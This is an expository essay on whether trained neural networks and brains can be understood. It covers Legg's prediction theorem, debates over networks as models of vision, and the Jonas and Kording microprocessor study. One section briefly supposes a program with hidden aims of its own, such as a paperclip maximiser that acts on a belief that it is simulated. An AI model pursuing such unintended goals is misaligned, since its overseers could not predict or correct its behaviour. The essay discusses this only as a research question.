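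A brain's way of learning may be simple even if nobody can compress what it has learned. The human genome contains at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, or about 750 megabytes. Much of that is redundant, and most of the roughly 20,000 genes probably aren't specific to the brain. The genome's size limits how complicated the inherited part of the brain's anatomy and learning rules can be, but it puts no such limit on what a person learns in a lifetime.

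Lillicrap and Kording therefore suggest that neuroscientists should ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. Researchers who map connections would look for the large-scale anatomy and recurring circuit patterns that genes probably specify, and worry less about exactly which neuron connects to which. Researchers who record activity would ask what objective and learning rule could have produced it. Machine learning papers already take this approach, describing the architecture, learning rule, loss and data source without trying to explain the weights.

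Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, take a similar view of brains and artificial networks. They ask whether brains learn by a brute-force process like evolution, which blindly fits organisms to their surroundings. Artificial networks do well in realistic settings by adjusting millions of weights over millions of observations, without learning a simple description of the world that a person could read. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2024) applies this idea to animal vision, and its simulations suggest that such fitting is a workable way to learn to see. The fitting process is simple to state, although the models it produces are complex.

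In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of machine learning, draws a related lesson from the history of AI. In the 1970s DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used statistical methods that needed far more computation, and they won. Sutton finds the same pattern in chess, Go and computer vision. He concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that people should build in only the methods for acquiring them.

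This history shows that people are bad at writing such knowledge down in advance. It is weaker evidence that they could not read it afterwards, since recognising a good description can be much easier than inventing one.

Chess also shows that a system can perform very well without being opaque. Deep Blue beat Kasparov, although its engineers could explain every number in it. Sutton attributes the win to massive search, which made up for how little Deep Blue knew about chess, and learning played little part. Deep Blue shows that systems can perform equally well without having equal knowledge, so its success doesn't refute the claim that equally knowledgeable systems are equally hard to understand.

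### Matrices and labels

Yudkowsky and others have described AI models as "giant inscrutable matrices", meaning huge tables of numbers, and have suggested looking for something easier to understand. The online writer 1a3orn disagreed in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), arguing that matrices are the most readable option known to work. Brain cells fire at different times, which makes their signals harder to follow than those of a network whose layers compute in step. In an artificial brain with physical neurons, just measuring the strength of a connection could be a major undertaking, whereas a model's weights are in a file that anyone who has it can copy and inspect.

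1a3orn thinks the difficulty comes mostly from the subject matter. A network that recognises images can build up from lines and curves to eyes and faces. But people write about everything that exists, and about things that used to exist, might exist or could not exist. A model has to represent a great many of these things to predict text well. 1a3orn therefore predicted that any model as good at predicting text as a transformer, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, would also be very hard to interpret at first.

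The words "at first" matter because 1a3orn does not think anything is inscrutable in itself. Johannes Kepler discovered the laws of planetary motion using Tycho Brahe's vast tables of observations, which might have made an astronomer in 1600 despair. This example may be too encouraging, because the planets follow three short laws, and Lillicrap and Kording doubt that anything similar exists for balloons. The prediction is also hard to test, since every system that currently predicts text so well is a large neural network.

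In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, questions whether the alternatives to deep learning are clearer. He considers a well-known kind of diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler. Either can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. Wentworth argues that the diagram seems easy to understand mostly because of its labels.

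A computer would do the same calculations if the labels were random strings. The same arrows could also describe a person's sleep: the season affects room temperature and exercise, both affect sleep, and sleep affects the next day's productivity. For Wentworth, interpreting a model means finding out what its parts correspond to in the world, and a label doesn't establish that. Someone who finds a node labelled "tree" still has to check that it corresponds to trees, just as they would with an unlabelled unit in a neural network. He even thought it somewhat lucky that neural networks succeeded, because at least nobody wrongly believes they understand the units.

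The argument works best for diagrams that a computer has learned from data. People who design a model themselves can set the "season" node from a calendar and connect the "sprinkler" node to a sensor on the valve. Each label records what the designer decided to measure. A label can still be wrong, because sensors break, and many software bugs occur when a variable no longer holds what its name suggests. But the designer knows what the node is supposed to track and how to check it.

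Byrnes agreed with Wentworth's main point but thought the title went too far, because size also matters. If one model needs 5,000 unlabelled numbers for a task and another needs five, the one with five is easier to read. Someone could recover the missing labels in the sprinkler diagram by watching its five nodes for a few years and noticing which one repeated annually. But nobody can read a model with either a trillion or a quadrillion numbers. Byrnes expected a causal model with general intelligence to need billions of unlabelled nodes, which it would have to learn from data.

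### Two networks that draw the same skull

An experiment in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) directly challenges the idea that only the knowledge matters. It compared two networks that draw exactly the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and distance from the centre and returns the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture, so the picture shows the network's output for every input it can receive. The researchers could also make a picture of what each hidden unit does.

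The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked. Its units and connections had evolved over many generations, without a skull as the target. The second network learned to copy the finished skull by gradient descent. The evolved network was fairly orderly inside, but Kumar and colleagues call the trained one "fractured" and "entangled". A network is fractured if it handles a single idea in several disconnected places. It is entangled if things that should be separate affect one another, as when the units that change hair colour in a portrait also change the leaves in the background. The researchers compare this to messy code full of copied passages. When they varied the weights, the more orderly networks were also much better at producing meaningful variations of the picture.

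These two networks behave the same way, but one is easier to read than the other, so how a system came about can affect how readable it is. Nobody designed either network in detail, and the more readable one evolved, so the result doesn't particularly support the view that designing a system helps people understand it.

However, a network that draws one picture is only a toy example. The comparison may also favour evolution, because Picbreeder's visitors found the skull among pictures that evolved networks could already draw, whereas the trained network had to reproduce a target someone else had found. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the problem is having a single fixed target, rather than gradient descent itself, and they expect that evolution towards such a target would often produce similar disorder. They propose that large AI models have the same fault, but the skull experiment cannot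 establish that.

### A theorem about prediction

Some people look to mathematics for a reason that intelligent systems have to be complicated. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proved that a program able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex.

Legg considers endless sequences of zeros and ones that a computer program can generate. The complexity K of a sequence is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates it. The sequence 010101… has low complexity because a very short program generates it. A predictor is a program that reads the first part of a sequence and guesses the next bit. The complexity of a predictor p, written K(p), is the length of the shortest program that does the same job. Legg counts a predictor as having learned a sequence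 if it eventually stops making mistakes. He allows it unlimited time, memory and data.

For any predictor, one can build a sequence that it always gets wrong. Ask it for its first guess, and make the first bit the opposite. Show it that bit, ask for the next guess, make the second bit the opposite of that, and continue in the same way. Suppose a simple predictor guesses 0 at the start and afterwards guesses that the last bit will repeat:

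| Bits so far | Guess | Actual next bit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

The sequence is 1010…, and the predictor is wrong every time. A better predictor would detect the alternation, but the same method would then produce a different sequence that this predictor gets wrong.

This sequence is not much more complex than the predictor, p. A program can generate it by running p and flipping each prediction, which takes only a fixed number of extra bits, c, so the complexity of the sequence is at most K(p) + c.

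Now suppose that a predictor p can learn every sequence with complexity up to n. It cannot learn the sequence that always contradicts it, so the complexity of that sequence must be greater than n. But that complexity is at most K(p) + c. It follows that

K(p) + c > n, or K(p) > n − c.

If c were 100 bits, for instance, a predictor that could learn every sequence up to a million bits would need more than 999,900 bits. Legg also showed that a predictor only slightly longer than n bits is enough, so the limit is nearly exact.

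### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies only to predictors that can learn *every* sequence up to some complexity. A simple predictor can learn some sequences that are far more complex than it is. For example, a random string of a billion bits followed by endless zeros has very high complexity, but a program that always guesses 0 makes no mistakes after the random part ends.

The complexity in Legg's theorem is also different from the kind Lillicrap and Kording had in mind. They were thinking of facts about balloons, which a system can learn from experience. Legg points out that a predictor for his hardest sequences needs special information that it could not get by watching the sequence. Someone would have to build that information in.

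These sequences are also practically impossible to compute. Legg proved that one fixed, short predictor can learn any sequence whose first n bits a program can generate in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. Given n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and follows the first program in a fixed order that has matched the sequence so far. After 100 bits, it would have to run more than 10³⁰ programs for more than 10³⁰ steps each. Nobody could use this predictor, but its existence means that the theorem cannot explain why practical systems are complicated. They are more likely to be complicated because they need to make good guesses quickly and from limited data.

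Complexity in this sense is also different from being hard to read. A telephone directory is complex, since no short program could generate all its names and numbers, but anyone can read it. In 2017, a program called AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. In principle, rerunning its training program with the same random choices would produce the same weights, so a fairly short program specifies all of them. The weights therefore have low complexity for their size, yet nobody can tell from reading them why the program chooses one move over another.

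*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) has the same limitation. It defines a model's complexity as the length of the shortest program that computes the same thing, and proves that any explanation simpler than the model must get something wrong. This follows almost directly from the definition, because a simpler explanation with no errors would be a program shorter than the shortest one. The proof doesn't establish that the errors would be large or would matter.

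Legg did prove a limit on what people can know about such programs. For any consistent formal system that can express the question, there is a limit on complexity. For any level above that limit, nobody can prove within the system that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level. If such proofs existed, a short program could search for one and print the predictor it was about. That program would be a short description of the predictor, but the earlier theorem shows that such a predictor has no short description. Legg estimated that the limit would be around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and computer. He concluded that developing very general predictors would at some point have to become mainly experimental. But the result rules out only proofs of this general guarantee, and people might still be able to explain how a particular program predicts English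 text.

### Short programs that grow complicated

Wyeth applies Legg's theorem to language models, in an essay he describes as intuitive speculation with some mathematical support. He thinks a fairly short program could be intelligent, but it would learn and modify itself until "eventually it looks like noise". The algorithm that trains a transformer is short. But a trained language model can also learn from text it is given, for instance by picking up a new pattern from a few examples. The program that does this learning includes all the trained weights and is very complicated. Wyeth thinks Legg's theorem would lead us to expect this kind of complexity. However, no language model can learn every sequence up to some high complexity, so the theorem doesn't require the weights to be complicated.

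Wyeth's second reason is that a perfectly compressed file looks random, since any visible pattern would allow further compression. If understanding something means compressing it, a system with deep knowledge should look like noise from the outside. This is a good reason to expect that nobody could read the raw numbers at a glance. But a compressed novel also looks like noise, and anyone with the right software can recover the text. Trained networks are also far from perfectly compressed. Researchers can sometimes delete 95% of the weights with only a small loss of performance, although a network that began with a million weights would still have 50,000.

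His third reason comes from Blum's speedup theorem, a result in computer science that shows some problems have no fastest program. For any program that solves such a problem, another is much faster on all but a finite number of cases. A program can run faster by storing answers that a simpler program would have to work out. The stored answers make it longer and harder to explain, even though it does the same job. Blum's problems are artificial, but the trade-off between length and speed is common in practice.

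Wyeth concludes that starting with an elegant program would not make an AI safe if the program later became as tangled as a neural network. He still thinks a better understanding of intelligence would help, because people could then choose a system's goals more wisely.

### Two kinds of opacity

Philosophers of science use the term "inference-opacity" when experts cannot explain why a trained network gives a certain answer to a certain input, and "training-opacity" when they cannot explain how the training data produced the network's weights.

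To find the causes, one can start with a model that people find easy to understand, such as a short decision tree that sorts objects by colour and then shape, and give it one property of neural networks at a time. The tree is already nonlinear, as neural networks are. A rule can also use a continuous quantity, as they do, and still be clear, such as a rule about people over a certain height. The hidden units of neural networks combine several inputs into unnamed quantities, but people often use combined quantities, such as mass, which is volume times density. None of these properties makes a small model opaque. But a very deep tree is hard to follow, so size alone is enough to cause inference-opacity.

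Size alone does not cause training-opacity. In some very large statistical models, each number is a frequency that anyone could recompute from the data, such as how often a certain word appears in favourable reviews.

Training-opacity usually arises when a system learns a little at a time, in an order that affects the result. Suppose a program stores a single number, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each new value it sees. If it sees 4 and then 8, the number goes to 2 and then to 5. If it sees 8 and then 4, the number goes to 4 and stays there. Someone who knows the rule and both values, but not their order, cannot explain the final number. If the program took the average instead, the result would be 6 in either order. Neural networks also learn in small steps, so even a tiny one can have weights that nobody can account for without a record of its training.

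This method shows that size is sufficient for inference-opacity, but not that it is the only cause. The trained skull network was small enough for researchers to draw a picture of every hidden unit, yet it was still disorganised.

The distinction also limits what Lillicrap and Kording's advice could achieve. Someone who knows a learning rule does not necessarily know why a particular weight has its value. Developers of an artificial network could in principle save every batch of data and repeat the training, but researchers studying an animal would need a record of its whole life.

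### Unreadable knowledge, readable goals

There is a middle position between expecting to understand everything in a system and only how it learned. Perhaps nobody can read all of a system's knowledge of the world, but people can understand how the system is organised or what its goals are.

Suppose researchers found that a network stored its knowledge as a web of causes and effects with a billion nodes, and answered questions by applying a standard method of probabilistic reasoning to that web. They might not know what most of the nodes meant, but they would know how the network got from evidence to a conclusion. A designer who had built in the reasoning method would know this from the start.

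The same might be possible for goals. A program could use a learned model to predict the consequences of its actions, then choose the action that scored highest under a rule that people had written. Anyone could read that rule, even if the predictions came from an unreadable mass of numbers. If the program knew much more about the world than people did, they could hardly expect to understand everything it knew anyway.

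A scoring rule that worked would be difficult to write. A rule about points in a video game can refer to a number on the screen, but a rule about human welfare has to refer to something in the learned model. People would have to find the program's concept of welfare among its unreadable knowledge, and that concept might differ from theirs in unusual cases. Strange beliefs could also make a program's behaviour very hard to predict, even from a clear goal. A program that wanted only to make paperclips might come to believe that it was in a simulation, and that whoever ran the simulation would make real paperclips if the program did something else entirely.

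Current language models do not have this division. A single network holds what they know and determines what they do, so there is no separate scoring rule to read. Developers know exactly what the first stage of training rewards, which is predicting the next piece of text. But as Wyeth points out, training can produce a system with aims of its own, and he suspects that shorter, more elegant learning programs would have the same problem.

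The brain may not fit the middle position either. If Byrnes is right that the neocortex's learning algorithm is simpler than the circuits behind inborn drives and reactions, it may be easier to understand how people learn than what they want.

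## Why networks are or are not taken as models of the brain

If nobody can write down what a brain has learned, researchers can instead train an artificial network to do the same tasks and study the network. Many neuroscientists have done this since the mid-2010s, especially to study vision. Critics object that a network might do these tasks by quite different means, in which case studying it would reveal little about the brain.

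### Training a network on an animal's task

Neuroscientists call this approach goal-driven modelling. They choose an architecture loosely based on part of the brain and train it on something the animal has to do, such as recognising objects. They compare the network's units with recordings from the brain only after training has ended and the weights are fixed.

Earlier methods of modelling the visual cortex had limited success. In monkeys and people, signals from the eyes pass through a series of areas in the cortex, starting with V1 and ending with the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which helps to recognise objects. Researchers could design a fair model of V1 by hand, because many of its neurons respond to edges at particular angles, but they did not know how to model the later areas. Deep networks fitted directly to recordings did poorly on new pictures, because an experiment could record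 responses to perhaps 10,000 pictures, far too few to determine the weights. Labelled photographs are much easier to collect than recordings, and researchers had millions of them.

There is also reason to expect a network trained to recognise objects in photographs to resemble the brain, which evolution and experience have made good at the same task. If the task is hard enough, a given kind of architecture may have only a few ways to learn it, so a network that becomes good at it should arrive at something like the brain's solution. Similarly, sharks are fish and dolphins are mammals, but they have similar shapes because few shapes are good for swimming fast.

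A network can be a model of the brain without having identical constraints. Convolutional networks, the usual choice for vision, apply the same small set of weights at every position in a picture. The brain seems to have nowhere to store a shared copy of such weights. But edges look much the same on the left of a scene as on the right, so cells that learn separately should end up with similar weights anyway.

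The weakest step is the assumption that there are few solutions. The two skull networks that Kumar and colleagues compared produced the same picture with very different internal organisation. A goal-driven modeller could reply that there are many ways to draw one picture but far fewer ways to recognise objects in any position and any light. That is plausible, but nobody knows how many solutions the harder task has.

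### Objective, learning rule and architecture

In 2019 Blake Richards and colleagues, including Lillicrap and Kording, proposed a more general version of this idea. They suggested that neuroscientists describe a brain circuit the way engineers describe an artificial network, by its architecture, its learning rule and its objective (the quantity that learning should improve).

Such a description can explain why neurons respond as they do. For example, researchers trained a simple network to reconstruct natural pictures while keeping as few units active as possible. The units came to respond to edges at particular angles, like neurons in V1, although nobody had designed them to. The objective, the pictures and the architecture together explain the result. Yamins similarly argues in *An Optimization-Based Approach to Understanding Sensory Systems* that many network models of the brain are best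 understood as products of optimisation under the constraints of a task.

An engineer can look up a network's objective in its code, but a neuroscientist has to infer the brain's, and several objectives might fit the same behaviour. Different brain areas might also have different objectives. If Byrnes is right about inborn reactions, some circuits may have no objective that anyone could state briefly.

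### Crick's complaint

Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA and later turned to neuroscience, was sceptical of neural networks as models of the brain when backpropagation was still new. In *The recent excitement about neural networks*, Crick (1989) allowed that the new algorithms had seemed to promise a fresh approach to how the brain computes, but wrote that most of the networks were "unrealistic in important respects". The usual example is the backward pass of backpropagation. Crick also cited Jacob's essay on evolution as a tinkerer, which offers another reason for doubt, since a tinkerer's solution need not look like the one a mathematical procedure finds.

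Every model leaves something out, so listing differences between an artificial network and the brain is not enough to refute the network as a model. A critic also has to show that a missing feature changes what the system computes. For example, neurons may use spikes only to send a graded signal down a long fibre, in which case an artificial unit that outputs a graded number loses nothing important. But if the exact timing of spikes carries information, the artificial unit discards it.

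### The two clocks

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* that a network could predict brain activity very well without sharing the brain's mechanism. They give the example of a digital clock, which can perfectly predict the time on a mechanical one although the two have almost nothing in common inside. Reading the time on both clocks would never reveal this difference, but letting the mechanical clock's spring run down would, because only that clock would stop.

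Many properties occur together in ordinary photographs, so a network and a brain can easily seem to respond to the same property when they don't. Cats, for example, have both a cat's shape and a cat's fur. If a network responded to the fur and a brain to the shape, their activity would still rise and fall together.

Networks do take such shortcuts. When researchers added a pixel to each photograph that indicated its category, networks learned to rely on the pixel, even when people could hardly see it. In a later test, networks that classified pictures by small patches of pixels matched the activity of monkey IT as well as ordinary networks did, provided the researchers chose suitable positions for the patches.

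Bowers and colleagues want experiments that change one property at a time. If a picture has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, people call it a cat, but networks often call it an elephant. This result shows a specific difference between networks and people that researchers can try to remove. An average score over thousands of varied photographs does not show why a network matches the brain.

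They also doubt that human vision is optimised for classifying objects. JIM, a model from 1992, is based on the idea that vision builds a description of objects from their parts and the relations between them. It accounts for several findings about human vision that current networks do not. But it works only on simple line drawings, so it cannot be tested on benchmarks that use photographs.

### The modellers' replies

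In *Let's move forward*, one of the replies published alongside the article, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues argued that a science of vision needs models that accept any image, and that their critics had offered no better model. They wrote that separate models of separate illusions often cover "a near-zero fraction of image space". They planned to turn the psychological findings into new tests on Brain-Score, a public platform that ranks models by how well they match brains and behaviour.

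In another reply, Golan, Taylor and colleagues described networks as a language for stating hypotheses. Suitable networks can approximate any dynamical system, so the failure of one model cannot refute them all. A failure can also lead to a better model. For example, the discovery that networks rely on texture prompted new training methods that made them rely more on larger-scale structure. Golan and colleagues see this as the kind of progress that Doerig and colleagues describe in *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022). However, a language that can express any mechanism gives no reason to think that the brain uses a particular one, so the claim that networks resemble the brain has to rest on particular networks.

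Other commentators took positions in between. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, expected many of today's limitations to disappear as deep neural networks (DNNs) improve, and wanted models that both predict and explain. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, agreed that networks often use different strategies from people, and reported that the problem was getting worse as networks became larger and more accurate. This counts against the simplest version of the goal-driven argument, which implies that a network should become more like the brain as it gets better at the task. Linsley and Serre still thought that better training data and learning algorithms could fix the problem.

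In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues replied that they had never proposed abandoning networks, and modifying them was the first of four approaches they had recommended. They complained that DiCarlo's group had not addressed the problem of the clocks, and they seem to be right. The best available model can still be a poor one, so the lack of a better model does not show that a network predicts well because it shares a mechanism with the brain. The modellers also have a point, because a model that cannot take a photograph as input leaves out much of what makes recognition difficult.

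### What each side compares

Some of this disagreement arises because people compare networks and brains at different levels. In Marr's terms, the two clocks are alike at the computational level, since both keep time, and different at the two levels below. The main claims about vision can be sorted in the same way:

| Level | Claimed likeness | Claimed difference |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Both recognise objects despite changes in position, size and light | Vision may serve to describe the surroundings, with naming objects as a by-product |
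| Representation and algorithm | Successive layers resemble successive brain areas | Networks often rely on texture where people rely on shape |
| Implementation | Units add up weighted inputs and apply a threshold | Neurons send spikes and have far more complicated chemistry |

Crick's complaint is mostly about implementation, as is much of a commentary by the biomedical engineer Moshe Gur, who thought even the critics had conceded too much. Gur argued that the visual cortex has only about four main areas in sequence, while networks often have more than 20 layers. He also argued that connections in the cortex are sparse, while a typical network connects every unit to all the others. The point about connections does not apply to many networks used to model vision, because units in convolutional layers receive input only from a small patch of the previous layer.

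Gur also argued that people see too quickly for such a sequence of stages, since they can recognise a turtle in a small pattern of dots shown for about 50 milliseconds. But the brain can keep working on the picture after it disappears.

The philosopher Ezequiel López-Rubio accepts many of the biological differences but still thinks networks represent the brain. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, report his view that the likeness probably extends from overall inputs and outputs down to some intermediate level, but not to the electrical signals at synapses. This view is compatible with nearly everything Crick wrote.

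Separating the levels does not settle the dispute with Bowers's group. Goal-driven modellers claim that networks and brains do the same job, and also that a network's intermediate layers resemble particular brain areas. The second claim is about representation, and the example of the cat and the elephant is evidence about it.

### One black box for another

Even a network that works like the brain might not help anyone understand the brain if nobody understands the network. Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, argues that as models of neurons have become more accurate, they have provided less understanding. One of her examples is software that infers an intended arm movement from activity in the motor cortex so that a person can control a robotic limb.

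For nearly three decades researchers used a simple method called the population vector algorithm. It assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction and fires less as the intended movement turns away from it, following a cosine curve. Suppose four neurons prefer right, up, left and down. Each fires 10 times a second at rest and 15 times for a movement in its preferred direction. For a movement that goes 3 units right for every 4 up, the algorithm works as follows:

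| Preferred direction | Firing rate | Change from rest | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 13 | +3 | 3 right |
| Up | 14 | +4 | 4 up |
| Left | 7 | −3 | 3 right |
| Down | 6 | −4 | 4 up |

The contributions add up to 6 right and 8 up, which is the correct direction. The algorithm also assumes that preferred directions are evenly spread. If a fifth neuron preferred right, the total would be 9 right and 8 up, which points too far to the right. Researchers now think both assumptions are false, although the brain compensates for the uneven spread when it controls a device in real time.

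Anyone who knows this method can see roughly what will happen if a neuron fires more, without calculating anything. Chirimuuta treats this ability as a mark of an intelligible model. Later decoders that use trained networks predict movements more accurately but offer no such insight. In a 2021 version of the argument, she added that writing out a network's equations by hand would not help much, because they would still be "far less intelligible than their low-tech predecessors".

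Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, accept that accurate models may be harder to understand, but argue that neuroscientists want to understand the brain, and a model that is hard to understand can still teach them a great deal about it. In Crook and Kästner's view, people understand something to the extent that they can roughly predict it, answer many kinds of question about it, and describe how to control it. A complicated network might help with all three once researchers had analysed it.

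Chirimuuta's own example gives some support to Crook and Kästner's distinction. The population vector algorithm was easy to understand, yet after decades of using it neuroscientists still disagreed about what the motor cortex encodes. A network is also easier to study than a brain, because researchers can show it millions of pictures and silence any unit they like. But Crook and Kästner assume that people can interpret the network with enough work, and their reply also depends on the network being like the brain in the relevant respects. If the network only produces similar outputs by a different mechanism, as two clocks can, researchers could understand it completely and learn little about the brain.

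### Machine minds

If networks closely resemble brains, experiments on them could replace some experiments on animals. The resemblance might also bear on whether machines can have minds. Functionalists think that having a mind depends on how a system's internal states relate to its inputs, its outputs and one another, whatever the system is made of. For them, a network organised like a brain in the right respects would have a mind too. Early AI researchers required even less resemblance, according to Paul and Patricia Churchland's *Could a machine think?* (Scientific American, 1990). They thought that neither the material nor the brain's own way of computing matters, so long as a machine turns the same inputs into the same outputs. Buijsman and Durán report that López-Rubio identifies the mind with the brain's synaptic weights, so on his view it matters a good deal whether a network's weights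 play a similar role. Biological naturalists, such as the philosopher John Searle, think that minds depend on what living brains physically do. They can accept that a network computes exactly what a brain does and still deny that it has a mind, just as a perfect simulation of a stomach would not digest anything.

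## Whether a complete wiring diagram is enough

Researchers who doubt that a trained network can stand in for the brain can try to map the brain itself. A connectome is a map of the neurons in all or part of a nervous system and the connections between them. Biologists have had a connectome of a small worm since 1986 and one of an adult fruit fly's brain since 2024.

A connectome might fail to explain a brain because it leaves out facts that matter, or because nobody can interpret it. Researchers can study the second problem separately in a computer chip, because the chip's wiring diagram leaves out very little and engineers already know how the chip works.

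### Experiments on a games console

Jonas and Kording did to a real device roughly what Lazebnik had imagined biologists doing to a radio. They chose the MOS 6502, a processor that ran the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas writes that neuroscientists could not test their methods of analysis without much larger data sets, and could not tell whether such data would be useful without testing the methods. The two hoped to avoid this circular problem by studying a chip that offered unlimited data and whose workings were already known.

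The Visual6502 project had already dissolved the chip's casing in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced 3,510 transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. Engineers know exactly how a transistor behaves, so this map was enough to build a simulation that could run the original games. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, treating the games as behaviours and counting each time a transistor turned on as a spike.

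Jonas and Kording also knew what a good explanation of the processor would look like. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers (small stores that hold one number each). The part that adds consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Many engineering students learn this hierarchy, and Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether neuroscientists' methods would reveal it.

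### What the methods found

The first analysis used an algorithm to sort the transistors around three of the chip's registers into types by their connections, much as neuroscientists use wiring to classify cells. One type stored values, and two others mostly inverted signals, turning on into off and off into on. These patterns were real, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the sorting did not show how the processor works.

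Next came ablation. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling 1,565 of the transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped every game. A further 200 each stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

Calling some of those 186 "Donkey Kong transistors" would be misleading, because a transistor does something much more basic, such as one step in an addition, and a game depends on it only because of the sums the game does. Suppose that damage to one transistor stops the processor from carrying a 1 from the third binary digit to the fourth. A game that adds 7 and 2 would fail, but a game that adds 3 and 2 would still work because that sum doesn't need the carry. Testing a different set of games would have produced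 a different list of transistors.

Neuroscientists often draw tuning curves, which plot how strongly a neuron fires against some property of what an animal sees. Jonas and Kording plotted the activity of the chip's transistors against the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel. A few transistors were strongly tuned to particular brightnesses, but none of the five published examples had a direct role in setting the brightness. The apparent tuning probably arose because those transistors were more active at some stages of a game than at others. Averaging the activity within small regions of the chip was also misleading, because it produced rhythms that looked like brain waves but were only by-products of the computation.

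They also tried to estimate connections from activity alone, using a method called Granger causality. One signal "Granger-causes" another if the past of both predicts the second better than the second's past alone. The method correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. But in Donkey Kong it found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Such errors are hard to avoid because two parts can help predict each other just because something else drives both.

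The last method, dimension reduction, tried to describe all 3,510 transistors with a few shared signals. It approximated the activity of transistor i at time t as

wᵢ₁h₁(t) + wᵢ₂h₂(t) + … + wᵢ₆h₆(t),

where the h's are six signals common to the whole chip, the w's are how much of each signal the transistor follows, and none of these numbers is negative. When Jonas and Kording compared the six signals with 25 known ones, some matched the chip's clock and another matched its switching between reading and writing memory. These are real and important signals. But a clock shows when each step happens and not what the step is, and the researchers could recognise it only because they had a list of known signals to compare.

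### Whether better experiments would have worked

The study divided neuroscientists before publication. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016) reports that some workshop attendees said they had thought of the same idea years earlier, while others accused Jonas of attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist, called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He pointed out that brains behave variably, have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and change their connections whenever they learn. Brains also evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip, so he saw no reason to expect the same methods to work on both.

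Jonas and Kording agreed that generalising from chips to brains requires care, but argued that many of the differences make the chip easier to study, since it has far fewer parts, only one type of part and no randomness. This answers concerns about size and noise well, but is less convincing about damage. Benster notes in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* that losing a transistor tends to crash a program or do nothing, whereas losing neurons often changes behaviour slightly. When researchers destroyed small groups of neurons in young zebrafish, some of the fish swam less vigorously, but destroying one area that seemed important for swimming made them swim more often. Destroying parts may therefore reveal more about a brain than about a chip, though results like these still don't explain how the fish swims.

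Another objection is that simpler programs would have isolated the chip's functions. Jonas and Kording agreed that if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation, the ablations would have identified the transistors needed for it. But they replied that neuroscientists have the same problem, because it is extremely hard to get an animal to do something that uses only one kind of computation.

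An experimenter could get round that obstacle by stimulating the parts directly. Benster suggests starting with one transistor, then a handful, then a small circuit, setting the inputs each time and recording the output. A gate with two inputs has only four cases to try. If the output is off when both inputs are on, and on in the other three cases, the gate is a NAND gate, one of the standard types. After identifying the gates, the experimenter could go on to the adders, and then use the wiring diagram to see how everything fits together. This would probably work on the 6502. But Benster concedes that nobody knows where one module of the brain ends and the next begins, or whether the brain has such modules at all.

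Engineers did reverse engineer the chip, and Jonas and Kording acknowledged that their study would have been impossible without the Visual6502 map. But the people who read such maps already know what a transistor does and that processors contain registers and adders. Jonas and Kording wrote that if they had known about adders, they could have searched for them. They concluded that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with the field's current approaches.

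*Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits*, a 2021 reply to the study, supports this conclusion with the example of a circuit of fewer than a hundred neurons that tracks which way a fruit fly is facing. Its author worked out the circuit's effective layout from the wiring, then used a computer to find connection strengths that would make it work as a compass. This was possible partly because neuroscientists already knew what the circuit was for.

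### One diagram, two behaviours

The chip's wiring diagram was enough for an exact simulation because every transistor follows the same known rule. Neurons differ, and a connectome does not record most of the differences. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) lists some of what is missing, including the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. A connectome does show how many synapses join two neurons, which is a rough guide to connection strength.

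Even a two-neuron circuit shows why strength matters. Suppose neurons A and B each receive a steady input of 1 and inhibit each other with strength w, so that their activities a and b settle where

a = max(0, 1 − wb) and b = max(0, 1 − wa).

If w is 0.5, both neurons settle at 2/3, whatever their starting activities. If w is 2, the neuron that starts out more active settles at 1 and silences the other. The two circuits have the same wiring diagram, but only the one with strong inhibition can store a memory of which neuron started out more active.

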